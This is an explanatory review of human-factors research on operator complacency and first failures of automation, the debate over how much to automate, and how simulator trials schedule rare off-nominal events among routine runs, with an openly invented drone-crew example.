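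*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people detect automation failures while doing other tasks. Forty people flew a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants the automation's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability detected far fewer of the automation's failures than people with changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or changing.

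Reduced monitoring can explain why these participants kept missing failures, especially since the problem disappeared when nothing else competed for their attention. Surprise at a first failure cannot explain it, because they experienced failures repeatedly. A busy crew may therefore keep missing failures long after the first.

Because highly reliable automation rarely fails, its operators seldom expect a failure and may miss one altogether when it happens, as Molloy and Parasuraman argued in 1996.

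### When a diagnostic aid is wrong for the first time

Researchers in Berlin varied participants' experience with an aid before it failed. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, a warning light came on and the aid proposed a diagnosis. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds. The software could therefore record which readings they had opened.

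In two earlier studies with this simulation, 21% and 75% of participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two larger experiments. In the first, 42 engineering students worked with one of three aids, and another 14 worked without one. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it, although 13 of the 14 without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

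Of the 18 students who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, while the students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit. Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of the 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in.

The second experiment tested this suspicion and compared first failures with second ones. It used 88 engineering students in four equal groups. For half of them, the aid's diagnosis of the very first fault was wrong. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one at the end. The numbers who followed the critical diagnosis were:

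| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Second failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Altogether, 9 of 44 students (20.5%) followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 2 of 44 (4.5%) followed its second. The difference was statistically significant, but the numbers are small, and totals of 8 and 3 would not have been significantly different.

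Errors depended on whether the aid had ever failed, while the number of correct diagnoses it had given had no significant effect. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made fewer errors than those who had seen five. If people relied on the aid a little more after every success, the students who had seen 20 should have made more. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, a shorter account of the same experiment, reports that everyone had first passed a 45-minute test of finding and managing faults by hand, so lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

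An early failure also lowered the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their behaviour did not change back. Over the whole session, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. Testers therefore cannot rely on a trust questionnaire to show that an injected failure's effect on later runs, called carryover, has worn off.

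To find out what people had taken in, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the critical decision and questioned them. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without giving a clear reason.

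Only four of the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble remembering. This supports the idea of looking without seeing, though people who have just accepted a diagnosis may also misremember the readings as supporting it.

Both forms of inattention are more consistent with low expectation and reduced monitoring than with lost skill. The first experiment tested skill directly by removing the aid for the last 40 minutes. No group had become worse at diagnosing faults. Students whose aid had only advised them had improved at keeping the oxygen level stable by hand, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs had become slightly worse. The students had used the aid for only two hours, so the experiment probably understates the loss of skill that months of disuse would cause.

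### The lumberjack claim

The last result raises the question of how much the machine should do. Wickens argues that a higher degree of automation helps more when the automation works and does more harm when it fails, particularly the first time. This is known as the lumberjack claim, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

The degree of automation is how much of the perceiving, judging, deciding and acting the machine does. Wickens gives the example of a device that helps pilots avoid collisions. At a low degree of automation, it displays all nearby aircraft. At a higher degree, it displays only the aircraft that poses the greatest threat. At a still higher degree, it suggests maneuvers, such as climbing or turning left. At the highest degree, it tells the pilot to climb or makes the aircraft climb automatically.

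The lumberjack claim is about differences between system designs, while the first-failure effect is a difference between the first automation failure an operator encounters and later ones. Either could be true without the other. For example, if failures were harder to handle in highly automated systems than in less automated ones, but the first was no harder than later ones, the lumberjack claim would hold without a first-failure effect.

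Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the main evidence, a pooled analysis of 18 studies, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation was associated with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and less situation awareness. Wickens notes that the link with awareness was weak and does not prove that lost awareness caused the worse performance. The studies also included few professional operators in realistic settings.

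The robotic-arm experiment that Li, Wickens, Sarter and Sebok published in 2014 follows the predicted pattern. The autopilot group did best on the routine runs and worst on the seventh run, when the guidance failed. The researchers tested 36 people and measured how often the arm hit a table or entered a forbidden zone on the failure run. The guidance line helped people who steered with it on the routine runs and added little harm when it was wrong. So the harm seems to have come mainly from letting the machine act, which would make an aid that only informs the operator a fairly safe choice. Each person faced only one failure, so the experiment cannot show whether the autopilot group would have done better on a second.

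The Berlin results fit the claim less well. The wrong diagnosis misled 6 of 14 students whose aid only diagnosed faults, 7 of 14 whose aid also listed the right actions, and 5 of 14 whose aid carried them out. With groups this small, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. But the claim held for some other measures. Students with the most automated aid accepted its diagnoses faster (after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two groups) and skipped more of the checks that the most complex faults required.

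The experiments may disagree because they added automation at different points in the task. All three Berlin aids gave the same wrong diagnosis, and every student had to accept or reject it before anything happened. In the robotic-arm experiment, the autopilot was already steering the arm towards the table, and the operator had to notice and stop it.

### The dispute over control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack claim applies to professionals doing complex work. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Contrary to the claim, awareness rose with more automation. The experiment found no effect on workload or performance after failures.

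They had already lost confidence in such models over several years. In a talk, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, went back over four control-room studies, including this one:

- In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and crews stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched for episodes in which crews had lost track of the process. They found 17 probable cases against 127 in which the crew had kept up, and after expert review they concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. The study did not vary the degree of automation, so it could not compare high with low.
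- With data from 1998, they tried to rank six realistic scenarios by degree of automation, using logs of what the automatic devices had done. Depending on the formula, they could produce almost any ranking.
- In a 2002 study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after failures. Most participants were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.
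- In the experiment with licensed crews, the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack claim. They reported more difficulty staying in the loop as automation increased.

The failed ranking may be the most serious problem for designers. A rule about degrees of automation is little use in a plant where nobody can say which of two arrangements is more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, ask why design guidance still depends on a model whose predictive value is in doubt.

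Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment with licensed crews was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, while the automated procedure system kept working. A more capable aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack claim is about failures of the aid itself. The awareness questionnaire asked operators how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also had only eight crews and did not measure routine performance. Wickens and colleagues add that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings.

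Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, accepts most of these objections but thinks the broken valve was a fair test, because it resembles many automation failures in service. Endsley also objects that a valve stayed open in all four of each crew's scenarios, so a crew would hardly have been surprised after the first. This leaves eight first encounters, or about two for each of the four degrees of automation if the researchers spread them evenly. The experiment may provide some evidence about how professionals handle a fault they have come to expect, but it provides almost none about first failures.

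Endsley also points to the many aircraft accidents in which experienced crews lost track of their automation. These accidents show that experts are not immune. But accident records leave out the flights on which crews recovered, so they cannot show that a higher degree of automation makes failure more likely.

An experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Manzey and colleagues describe, is better evidence. Airline pilots in a simulator dealt with ice on the wings or tail. One aid identified the kind of icing, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots made better decisions with either aid than without one when the aid was accurate, but worse decisions when it was wrong. The aid that made recommendations did more harm when wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning include this experiment in their list of realistic studies, but they record only its result for routine performance.

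Wickens and colleagues concede that the question is still open for real work settings. Settling it would take professional crews, at least two degrees of automation, and one unannounced failure of the aid itself per crew. This would be expensive because researchers would need about 42 crews for each degree of automation to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 60%.

### Transparency displays as a remedy

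If the lumberjack claim is right, designers can make failures less harmful by automating less, but they then lose some of the routine benefit. Wickens instead proposes transparent displays, which explain in pictures or words what the automation is doing and why, or clearly present the raw data it is using. If the first failure is so harmful because operators have lost awareness, such a display should reduce the harm without worsening routine performance.

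The air traffic experiment with 48 participants tested this idea. A side view of the aircraft's heights reduced the effect of the aid's first failure. It also slightly improved routine performance, measured by the number of conflicts that participants resolved without letting two aircraft come too close. Participants who had the side view also answered questions about the traffic, such as a flight's relative altitude, more accurately.

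This is good evidence that the side view helps controllers, but less clearly evidence that transparency remedies automation failures. The ordinary radar showed height poorly, so the side view might have helped controllers just as much without an aid. The experiment also did not test what happens when a less automated aid fails, so it could not show whether the side view removes the extra harm that comes with a higher degree of automation.

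A display also helps only if people take in what it shows. Some of the Berlin students opened every relevant reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. A low nitrogen flow looks wrong only to someone who remembers what the flow should be if the diagnosis is correct. A display that marked the mismatch might have caught the attention of students who were checking the readings out of habit.

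## How a test plan places rare events among routine runs

Testers who bring twelve crews to a simulator for two days want many routine runs, to measure how well the system normally works. They also want failures that the crews don't expect, but each crew can meet its first failure only once. In 2003, Foyle and Hooey published a method that is meant to provide both in one trial. It grew out of two NASA simulator experiments in which pilots taxied an airliner between runway and gate in poor visibility.

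### Surprises only at the end, or in nearly every run

Foyle and Hooey were responding to two habits they had seen among system engineers. One engineer mainly wanted to demonstrate a new system's benefits. Fearing that off-nominal events would "contaminate" the routine data, this engineer would accept one only in each participant's last run. The designers of the two alerting systems described earlier worried about wasting simulator time and filled nearly every run with alerts.

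Off-nominal runs reveal things that routine runs cannot, but a bad enough event changes how people behave in later runs. Holding a single event until the end avoids this but leaves most of the possible problems untested. If alerts are constant, there is no normal behaviour to test.

Mixing the two kinds of run also makes the off-nominal data easier to interpret. Testers can compare the minutes before an event with the same part of a routine run. If the crew was performing as usual until the event, the event probably caused whatever changed afterwards. Testers can also use the routine runs to measure the size of the effect. If pilots normally taxi at 15 knots and slow to 12 in an unexpected patch of fog, the fog has reduced their speed by 20%.

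The routine runs should vary too. Foyle and Hooey include ordinary complications, such as an instruction to wait at a runway or a change of route. Participants then can't treat every change of plan as a sign that the testers have staged a rare event.

### Choosing the events

The testers begin by listing what could go wrong between the operator and the rest of the world, in four classes:

- unexpected changes in the environment or in operations
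- interactions with other people
- interactions with other equipment
- partial or total failures of the system under test

Experts and future users meet in focus groups to suggest examples in each class and rate how critical they are. The testers then look for the psychological construct (a mental state or process) that the critical examples have in common. For example, worries about several different displays may all be worries about complacency. The testers can then use a single event to probe the shared concern, and use the construct to decide what to measure. If they suspect that pilots trust a map of airport traffic too much, they can measure how late pilots brake for an aircraft missing from the map.

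Foyle and Hooey give one example from their experiments for each class:

| Class | Event | Constructs | Disruptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or operations | Red stop lights appear across the taxiway | Situation awareness, display capture | Moderate |
| Other people | The controller sends the aircraft to the wrong concourse | Complacency, depth of processing | Low |
| Other equipment | An aircraft that the map does not show crosses the pilot's path | Complacency, trust, situation awareness | Moderate |
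| System under test | The captain's head-up display shows a different route from the map | Crew interaction, cross-checking | High |

A head-up display projects symbols onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot. Display capture occurs when the symbols keep the pilot's attention away from the view outside. Depth of processing is how thoroughly someone works through information, for instance by writing a message down and reading it back.

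Hooey, Foyle and Andre (2000), in *Integration of Cockpit Displays for Surface Operations*, used the last three of these events with 18 airline crews. On routine runs, crews taxied about 16% faster with the new displays than with a paper chart. They never took a wrong turn with the displays, but did in 22% of runs with the chart. The displays did less well on the off-nominal runs. When the head-up display showed a false route, seven crews stayed on the correct one, five left it but stopped immediately, and six followed the display until the controller had to re-route them. Some of those six captains ignored navigation advice from their first officers.

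Half the crews received their taxi instructions as text before landing. When these instructions contained a wrong clearance, all but one of these crews failed to notice the error while airborne. Yet 63% of pilots said they would prefer to receive instructions that early. A trial with only routine runs would have recorded this preference without revealing that crews could miss such an error.

### Rating how disruptive an event will be

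An event's disruptiveness includes its effects on the run in which it happens and on later runs. During the run, the event may change how participants use the system, where they look and which procedures they follow. Afterwards, participants may trust the system less or get along less well with each other. The testers give each event a single rating of low, medium or high before deciding where to place it among the runs.

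The conflicting routes rated high on both counts because the two pilots might argue and might stop trusting the display. The stop lights rated moderate because, although they required near-emergency braking, a pilot who missed them faced no consequences and was never told. The wrong clearance rated low because real controllers often amend their instructions, and the simulated controller corrected this one after 45 seconds whether or not the crew had noticed. Testers can therefore make an event less disruptive by planning how it ends.

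These ratings are forecasts, and even the same testers can make conflicting ones. Foyle and Hooey rated the undisplayed aircraft as moderate because pilots blamed a known limitation of airport radar and kept trusting the map. But Hooey and colleagues had not warned the crews about the radar and expected the event to lower trust in the map, so they always put it last. The testers could learn what the pilots would blame only by running the event.

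A safer approach is to try each event on a few people outside the trial and compare their routine runs before and after the event. The Berlin experiments showed that behaviour is a better guide to an event's effect than a trust questionnaire.

### Rules for placing the events

A session under this method has three parts: training, a main part that mixes routine and off-nominal runs, and one final run.

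**Routine runs should make up 80 to 90% of the total.** Participants should start each run expecting the system to work, so that they divide their attention as they would in service. Foyle and Hooey did not test different proportions, and they say the right one probably depends on the type and severity of the events. Their own experiments fell short of 80%. In the study with 18 crews, nine of the 14 runs (64%) were routine. In the other, which Foyle, Hooey and colleagues (2002) report in *HUD Symbology for Surface Operations*, 27 pilots each did 21 runs with three head-up displays, and only 12 of those runs measured routine performance. Pilots in both experiments may have been more watchful than intended.

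**Routine and off-nominal data should come from separate runs.** A pilot who stops for red lights has a lower average speed for reasons unrelated to the display, so Foyle and colleagues left three of every seven runs out of their routine speed and accuracy figures. Separate runs keep an event from distorting routine measurements, but the event can still affect the next run. To guard against this, only events rated low or moderate in disruptiveness go into the main part.

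In the routine runs, pilots would learn a route if they taxied it repeatedly, but if every route were different, one display might seem better only because its route was easier. Foyle and colleagues used a new route for each of the 21 runs and hid four standard stretches among them, each with three right-angle turns. Every pilot taxied each stretch once with each display, so the researchers could compare the displays on identical turns.

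An event belongs in training only if participants have to learn the right response. The red stop lights were not standard airport equipment, so the pilots practised with them in training. Without that practice, a pilot might not have known to stop, and a slow response would have reflected confusion about the lights instead of inattention. Pilots already know to brake for an aircraft crossing their path, so practising that event would only have taught them to look for it. In training they saw other aircraft moving about normally, but none that cut in front of them.

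During training, testers can save time by putting routine tasks and practice events in the same run, because they don't use those runs to measure performance. In the experiment with 27 pilots, pilots detected both the practised lights and the unpractised aircraft more slowly with one display, so practice had apparently not hidden the difference between displays. However, each pilot met a crossing aircraft three times in the day, once per display, which Foyle and Hooey think is about the limit before pilots start to expect one.

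**If two events share a run, the milder one should come first.** Pairing saves simulator time, but the earlier event can affect the response to the later one. A crew that has just avoided a collision may examine its next clearance unusually closely. A corrected clearance is much less likely to change how the crew reacts to a crossing aircraft.

One highly disruptive event is best saved for the final run, where any damage to trust or argument it causes can't affect later runs. But each participant then supplies only one observation, which is often too little to compare two versions of a system. Testers can still learn from watching what happens and interviewing people afterwards. In the head-up display event, for example, they found that first officers kept passing on what they saw on the map, while captains seldom mentioned what they saw on the head-up display.

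Foyle and Hooey credit the same technique to Wickens and Long, whose 1995 experiment kept the runway clear in every run until the last, when an aircraft moved onto it. This event truly surprised the pilots because nothing like it had happened before. In a mixed session, by contrast, the final event may be new in kind, but it is merely unexpected because the crew has already seen several other things go wrong. The crew may therefore respond better than they would to a true first failure.

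A fixed position can also bias a comparison. Hooey and colleagues always staged the crossing aircraft first without the map and later with a map that omitted it. Although practice should have helped the crews the second time, they began to brake closer to the crossing point and had to brake harder, at an average of 10.46 feet per second squared compared with 9.04. If practice helped at all, the experiment understated how much the incomplete map delayed them.

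### Events that no procedure covers

The obvious way to write an off-nominal event is to choose an emergency procedure and introduce the failure it is meant to handle. The procedure gives testers a clear standard for scoring, but this method covers only problems someone has already foreseen. NASA researchers have described two ways to go beyond those problems.

One of them comes from training. Owens and Crocker (2015), in *SimSup’s Loop*, describe how they wrote simulations for the ground team of LADEE, a spacecraft that orbited the Moon. (SimSup is short for simulation supervisor.) They treat the operator as part of a control loop. Someone sets a goal, a controller decides what to do, and an actuator does it. Sensors then report the result, and software estimates the state of the system from their readings. Meanwhile, the process under control depends on inputs such as electrical power and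 can suffer disturbances from outside. The scenario writer breaks one element at a time:

| Broken element | LADEE simulation | Typical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Control input | A colleague sends the command for safe mode by mistake | Every component may look healthy |
| Controller | A sign error spins a reaction wheel, which helps to turn the spacecraft, up to its top speed | Every component may look healthy |
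| Actuator | A short circuit switches off a reaction wheel | The team has less control over the spacecraft |
| Input to the process | Ground stations supply corrupted tracking data | Several components may seem affected |
| The process itself | Some solar cells are damaged | The control system may hide the fault |
| Disturbance | Radiation makes the computer restart shortly before a manoeuvre | Several components may seem affected |
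| Sensor | A sensor always reports the same antenna setting | Data are missing or false |

To find off-nominal cases, the test plan's writer starts with the losses the mission must avoid, such as failing to collect its scientific data, and works back to the conditions that could cause them and the control loops that keep those conditions in check. This usually yields far more cases than anyone could simulate, so the writer picks a set in which every element of the loop fails at least once.

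LADEE's experience suggests why this is useful. The team had written 29 contingency procedures, which concentrated on faulty sensors and actuators. In flight, the spacecraft had no significant actuator problems and few sensor problems, and most of the trouble came from elsewhere in the loop. On launch day, for example, the control software wrongly flagged normal behaviour as a fault and shut down all four reaction wheels. The team had rehearsed a different controller fault and solved this one within hours. No team without the training faced the same problem, so nobody can tell how much the rehearsal helped.

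Owens and Crocker recommend the loop for training and would keep procedure-based exercises for testing, by which they mean checking that a planned activity works. A trial of the joint system has a different purpose and can use the loop, with two precautions. First, operators need a reasonable chance of detecting the fault. The solar-cell damage was very hard to detect because the spacecraft had power to spare and mostly left those cells disconnected. It may have been good training, but missing it in a trial would reveal little about the operators' vigilance. Second, accidental simulator faults need different handling. Training supervisors can make one part of the exercise (a "freebie", as Owens and Crocker call it), but testers have to log it and usually exclude the run, because the other crews did not face it.

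The other approach is to build scenarios around competing threats, where fixing one problem makes another worse. Wu, Parisi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Simulation Fidelity Necessary for Evaluating Onboard Vehicle Capabilities and Crew Roles*, take their main example from the International Space Station. On 11 December 2013, software shut down the pump in one of the station's two external cooling loops because the loop had become too cold. Six alarms sounded in the first minute and more than 30 over the next half hour. With only one loop working, equipment might overheat. But if the cold loop kept cooling, a heat exchanger might freeze and break, and toxic ammonia could enter the cabin.

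Controllers on the ground restarted the pump with the ammonia bypassing the heat exchangers, but the loop stayed too cold. After a week of trying other remedies, they decided that astronauts would have to replace the pump module on a spacewalk. Wu and colleagues ask what a crew near Mars would have had to do alone, with a 20-minute delay on each message to Earth. They break the response into activities and list what a simulator would need for each. To test how a crew manages alarms, the simulator needs alarms that set one another off. To test troubleshooting, it needs controls and readings that respond realistically to what the crew tries, including when a correct procedure has an unexpected result.

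McTigue, Panontin and colleagues, in *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit*, write that such events are hard because the cause is unclear at first, the data are incomplete or wrong, no existing remedy fits, and time is short. They illustrate this with a training simulation for space station controllers. A computer failure cut off the data from a cooling loop inside the laboratory, and the trainees decided that restarting the computer could wait. The instructors then added an ammonia leak. The trainees could not see which loop was leaking, and the cooling system's configuration prevented them from isolating the leak.

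The instructors added the leak to emphasize the trainees' mistake. In a trial, that would give careless crews a harder problem than careful ones. Testers would have to schedule the leak at the same time for every crew, so that a crew that had restarted the computer would benefit from having done so.

In *Designing Realistic, Full-Mission, Human-in-the-Loop Aviation Simulation Studies*, Burian, Pruchnicki and Christopher (2011) advise researchers to find out early, before writing a detailed script, which abnormal conditions their simulator can reproduce realistically.

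### A worked example with drones

The following trial and its numbers are invented. A crew of two supervises four surveillance drones from a military ground station. The automation flies the drones and draws boxes around vehicles in the video. Twelve crews each complete 40 runs of 15 minutes over two days, after a morning of training. In every run they search an area and report the vehicles they find.

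Focus groups of drone operators suggest several dozen problems, from which the testers choose six:

| Event | Class | Construct | Disruptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone climbs by itself to avoid a ridge the crew has not seen | Environment or operations | Understanding of the automation | Low |
| Headquarters sends a search area with two digits swapped | Other people | Complacency | Low |
| The software leaves one clearly visible vehicle without a box | System under test | Complacency | Moderate |
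| The data link drops briefly, and a drone switches from "follow" to "hold" | Other equipment | Awareness of modes | Moderate |
| Fog reduces visibility below the detection software's limit | Environment or operations | Knowledge of limits | Moderate |
| A drone's displayed position drifts from its true position | Other equipment | Cross-checking, trust | High |

The climb is a correct action, included to catch crews that override anything unexpected. The swapped digits rate low for disruption because headquarters sends a correction after a minute in any case. The missing box would be more disruptive if the crews believed the software was perfect, so the testers tell them in training that it sometimes misses a vehicle. The drift rates high because a crew that discovers it will probably check the map against the camera for the rest of the session.

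When the testers check the list against the control loop, they find that none of the events breaks an actuator. They consider adding a jammed camera mount but leave it out because their experts think any crew would notice it at once.

The testers put the swapped digits and the missing box in the same run, with the digits first. This makes four off-nominal runs in the main part and one at the end, leaving 35 routine runs out of 40, or 87.5%. The gaps between events are uneven, so that crews can't predict the next one, and the order rotates:

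| Crews | Run 8 | Run 17 | Run 23 | Run 33 | Run 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | Climb | Link | Fog | Digits, then box | Drift |
| 2, 6, 10 | Link | Digits, then box | Climb | Fog | Drift |
| 3, 7, 11 | Digits, then box | Fog | Link | Climb | Drift |
| 4, 8, 12 | Fog | Climb | Digits, then box | Link | Drift |

Every event except the drift occurs equally often in each position, so practice and fatigue affect these events about equally. Each of the four main off-nominal runs also directly follows each of the others for three crews, so the testers can look for signs that one event changed the response to the next.

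In training, the crews learn to change a drone from "hold" back to "follow", because someone who did not know the command could notice the problem and still fail to fix it. The instructor switches the mode openly and never interrupts the link. The crews also learn to switch to an infrared camera and to match the map with the video, but the map and video always agree during training.

Suppose a crew usually takes 12 seconds to report a vehicle but takes 30 once the fog has thickened. The fog is probably the cause if the crew was still taking 12 seconds in the clear part of that run, but if it was already taking 30, the crew may have been tired. The testers also count how often each crew compares map and video in the routine runs before and after each event. A lasting increase in these comparisons after the link failure would mean that the testers had rated the failure too low and should save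 it for the final run of their next trial.

In run 40, the drift starts after five minutes and grows by one metre per second. The crew can see a discrepancy of about 60 metres, so the error becomes detectable at minute six. At minute ten, every crew receives a warning that the same drone has just enough fuel to fly straight home. If the crew sends it home on its false position, it may fly over enemy air defences, but working out its true position will use up fuel. The four minutes before the warning let the testers see whether the crew notices the drift without that distraction. Experienced operators agree beforehand on which responses are acceptable, since no checklist covers this situation.

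The trial yields 420 routine runs, 48 off-nominal runs from the main part and 12 responses to the drift. By run 40, though, every crew has seen five other unexpected events. If the testers mainly wanted to know how crews handle a first failure, they would make runs 1 to 39 all routine and give up the data from the other five events.

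## How many surprises one trial can carry

Each of the twelve crews in the invented drone trial met six unexpected events in 40 runs. Whether six is too many depends on what the testers want to measure. There are separate limits on how many unexpected events a run, a participant and a whole trial can have.

Within a run, testers have to be able to tell which event a crew is responding to. If the data link drops while a crew is still working out why the map looks wrong, testers can't tell which problem slowed the crew down. Using one event per run avoids this, and two can work if the first is mild and over before the second begins. Testers can also inject several failures at once, but they then learn how crews handle that combination, not each failure on its own.

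Participants' expectations limit how many surprises one trial can carry. Each off-nominal event that a crew notices leads it to expect more, so later events surprise it less than the first did.

The number of surprises a trial can produce therefore depends mostly on the number of participants. The drone trial collects 72 responses to off-nominal events, but only 12 come from crews that have not yet seen anything go wrong. If crews talk to each other, even fewer responses may be to a real surprise, because a crew that has heard about the drift will be looking for it.

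### The argument for one surprise per participant

In *Test Scenarios for Rare Events*, Newman and Foyle (2003) reviewed experiments on how pilots respond to rare events and concluded that most failure-detection experiments can get only one valid data point from each pilot. The argument is that testers want to know how people respond to an event they don't expect, but a participant who has met one injected event expects more. This expectation changes the response, and testers can't remove it before the next run.

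Some trials don't depend on surprise, though. Newman and Foyle describe an experiment in which Singer and Dekker (2000) had pilots fly 16 instrument approaches in a simulator with four different sets of displays. Systems failed on every approach. The researchers wanted to know which displays best helped pilots diagnose and correct failures, so it didn't matter that the pilots knew something would break. Newman and Foyle consider this design entirely appropriate. But they would give each crew only one run of another scenario, in which the crew might fly into a hillside on a bad-weather approach, because that scenario depends on surprise.

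A participant also has to notice an event to learn from it. In the taxiing experiments, pilots who missed the red stop lights were never told, so the next event may have surprised them as much as a first one. Expectation may also be specific to the kind of event. A crew that has caught a wrong search area from headquarters has learned to check its orders, but it has little new reason to doubt the map. Foyle and Hooey therefore allow two or three crossing aircraft in a day, which seems more generous than one data point per pilot. But they were asking when pilots begin to taxi differently, and a pilot's second response can differ from the first well before that.

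Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, had eight airline pilots land a simulated Boeing 727 in poor visibility, sometimes with a head-up display and sometimes with conventional instruments. Each pilot met an unexpected obstacle on the runway once under each condition. They took 4.13 seconds on average to respond with the head-up display and 1.75 seconds without it, and two never saw the obstacle with the display. Newman and Foyle report that pilots reacted faster the second time, and they think this makes more than one encounter per pilot highly questionable. If more pilots met the obstacle first with the head-up display, the order alone would explain part of the difference. Even if the order was balanced, only four pilots would have met it first in each condition.

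A run of successes doesn't seem to remove the expectation, since the Berlin students who had seen an early failure kept checking more even after their trust recovered. A break of several months might work better, but the testers would have to bring every crew back.

The argument also depends on the first event being a surprise. In one flight experiment, Newman and Quam (1982) told pilots that the study measured how accurately they followed a radio beacon. A safety pilot then secretly shut off the vacuum system that drives some of the instruments, and the pilots said afterwards that they had not expected it. Smith and Chappelow (1995) instead told helicopter pilots that they were on a simulator training sortie and then cut the engines. Newman and Foyle point out that pilots on such a sortie probably expect engine failures. A trial can therefore surprise each participant at most once, and not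 at all if a careless briefing leads participants to expect the event.

### What NASA's pooled data show

No single experiment has enough first events to settle how much the first one differs from later ones, so NASA-funded researchers combined the results of many. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled miss rates from 26 studies of pilots. (The number looks like 261 in the paper because a footnote mark follows it.) *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) used the 25 studies that could be classified by every factor of interest, and reported the same rates. The full report, *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2010), gives the counts behind those rates.

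The researchers had found more than 80 studies, including both of the taxiing experiments described earlier, and kept those in which the pilots had no training for the event and no hint that it might happen. The event had to have a clear start, such as a warning light coming on or an aircraft appearing on the runway, and call for a response that the experimenters could measure. It also had to be rare, with at most about one event per experimental condition. For each comparison, the researchers divided the total number of misses in all the relevant studies by the total number of events, so large studies counted for more than small ones.

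Pilots missed 32% of the events overall. All of these events were plainly visible to anyone who looked in the right place. The researchers then separated truly surprising first events from merely unexpected later ones:

| Where the event appeared | First events missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 94 of 195 (0.48) | 181 of 625 (0.29) |
| Outside the window | 80 of 161 (0.50) | 92 of 406 (0.23) |
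| Inside the cockpit | 14 of 34 (0.41) | 89 of 219 (0.41) |

(The table leaves out events from studies that did not report both where an event appeared and whether it came first.)

The gap is large for events outside the window but absent for events inside the cockpit. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots bring their expectations from real flying, where instruments fail far more often than aircraft stray onto runways, so a first cockpit event is less surprising. That is plausible, but the comparison rests on only 34 first events. By a rough calculation, the true difference inside the cockpit could be as much as 18 percentage points in either direction. This uncertainty matters for drone crews because their ground stations have no windows and they see nearly every event on a screen.

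Several other factors also affect the miss rate in the same data. Pilots missed 47% of events while cruising but 20% while taxiing, and 39% with a head-up display but 31% without one. When air traffic control sent an erroneous instruction, pilots missed the error 69% of the time if the instruction came only as text and 38% of the time if they also heard it. Gore and colleagues caution that participants in a simulation may go along with an odd instruction that they would question in real operations.

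The overall 32% miss rate can't include all of those erroneous instructions, because the comparison of text and voice covers 446 of them and the comparison by location has only 261 cockpit events. Pilots missed 285 of the 446, so including them all would raise the overall rate. An average miss rate for off-nominal events depends heavily on which events it includes.

### How much of the gap comes from being first

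Most of the studies supplied either first events or later ones, and only a few supplied both. The two columns of the table therefore compare different experiments as well as different positions in a session. Adding up counts in this way can create a gap that no experiment contains. Suppose pilots miss a hard event half the time and an easy event a fifth of the time, whether or not it comes first, and that experimenters mostly use the hard one as a first event:

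| | First events missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard event | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 |
| Easy event | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| Total | 47 of 100 | 23 of 100 |

The totals differ by 24 points although being first makes no difference at all.

Many of the first events in the pooled data came from studies of a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that draws the planned route as a path through the air. The display seems to hold the pilot's attention. Pilots using it missed 50 of 91 first events outside the window (55%), compared with 19 of 58 (33%) without it. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that these studies probably inflate the miss rate for first events.

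As a rough correction, leaving out the studies with the highway display lowers the miss rate for first events outside the window from 50% to 33%, compared with 23% for later ones. The gap shrinks from 27 points to about 10 and is no longer significant at the 5% level in a simple test (*p* = .09). The later events still include some that pilots met while using the highway display, so 10 points may be slightly too low.

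The significance tests in the original papers also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat every event as independent. Some pilots met several later events, so a pilot who is poor at noticing things contributes several misses. The 625 later events therefore provide less information than one event from each of 625 pilots would.

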